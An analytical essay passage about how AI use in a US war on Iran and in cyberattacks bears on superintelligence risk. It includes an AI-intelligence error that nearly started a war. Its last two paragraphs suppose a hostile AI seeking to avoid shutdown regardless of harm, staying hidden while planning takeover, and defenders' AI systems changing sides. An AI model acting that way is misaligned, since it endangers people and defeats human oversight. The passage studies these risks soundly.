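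A mistaken inference can be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to fighting. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* mentions a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence led the US to believe a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US discovered the error only after moving forces to make the ship submit to an inspection, and one source said the incident almost started a war.

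### Would a superintelligence have the same problems?

In both the cyberattacks and the war, AI greatly increased the number of actions without necessarily improving the decisions behind them. That was enough to seriously damage poorly protected organizations, but not to defeat a country. A superintelligence would, by definition, also have much better judgment than people. It would probably have found the school's website, and it might have seen that destroying 13,000 targets would not end the war. The failures of Maven's users are therefore poor evidence that a superintelligence would fail.

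The war is a poor comparison for other reasons, some of which would make a conflict easier for an AI system and some harder. The US wanted a political result, which depended on how Iran's leaders responded. A hostile AI system's only goal might be to stop people from switching it off, and it might pursue that goal regardless of how many people it harmed. But the US started with aircraft, missiles and bases, while an AI system would first have to build such things, seize them or persuade someone to use them on its behalf.

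The cyberattacks are more relevant, because breaking into computers requires little physical equipment. Even older models did real harm with simple instructions, so the attacks suggest a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, but not a maximum. The attackers mostly wanted money and could tolerate being noticed, while a system planning a takeover would need to stay hidden for much longer. The defenders' own AI systems were also not working for the attackers, so the attacks don't test Karnofsky's warning that such systems might change sides.
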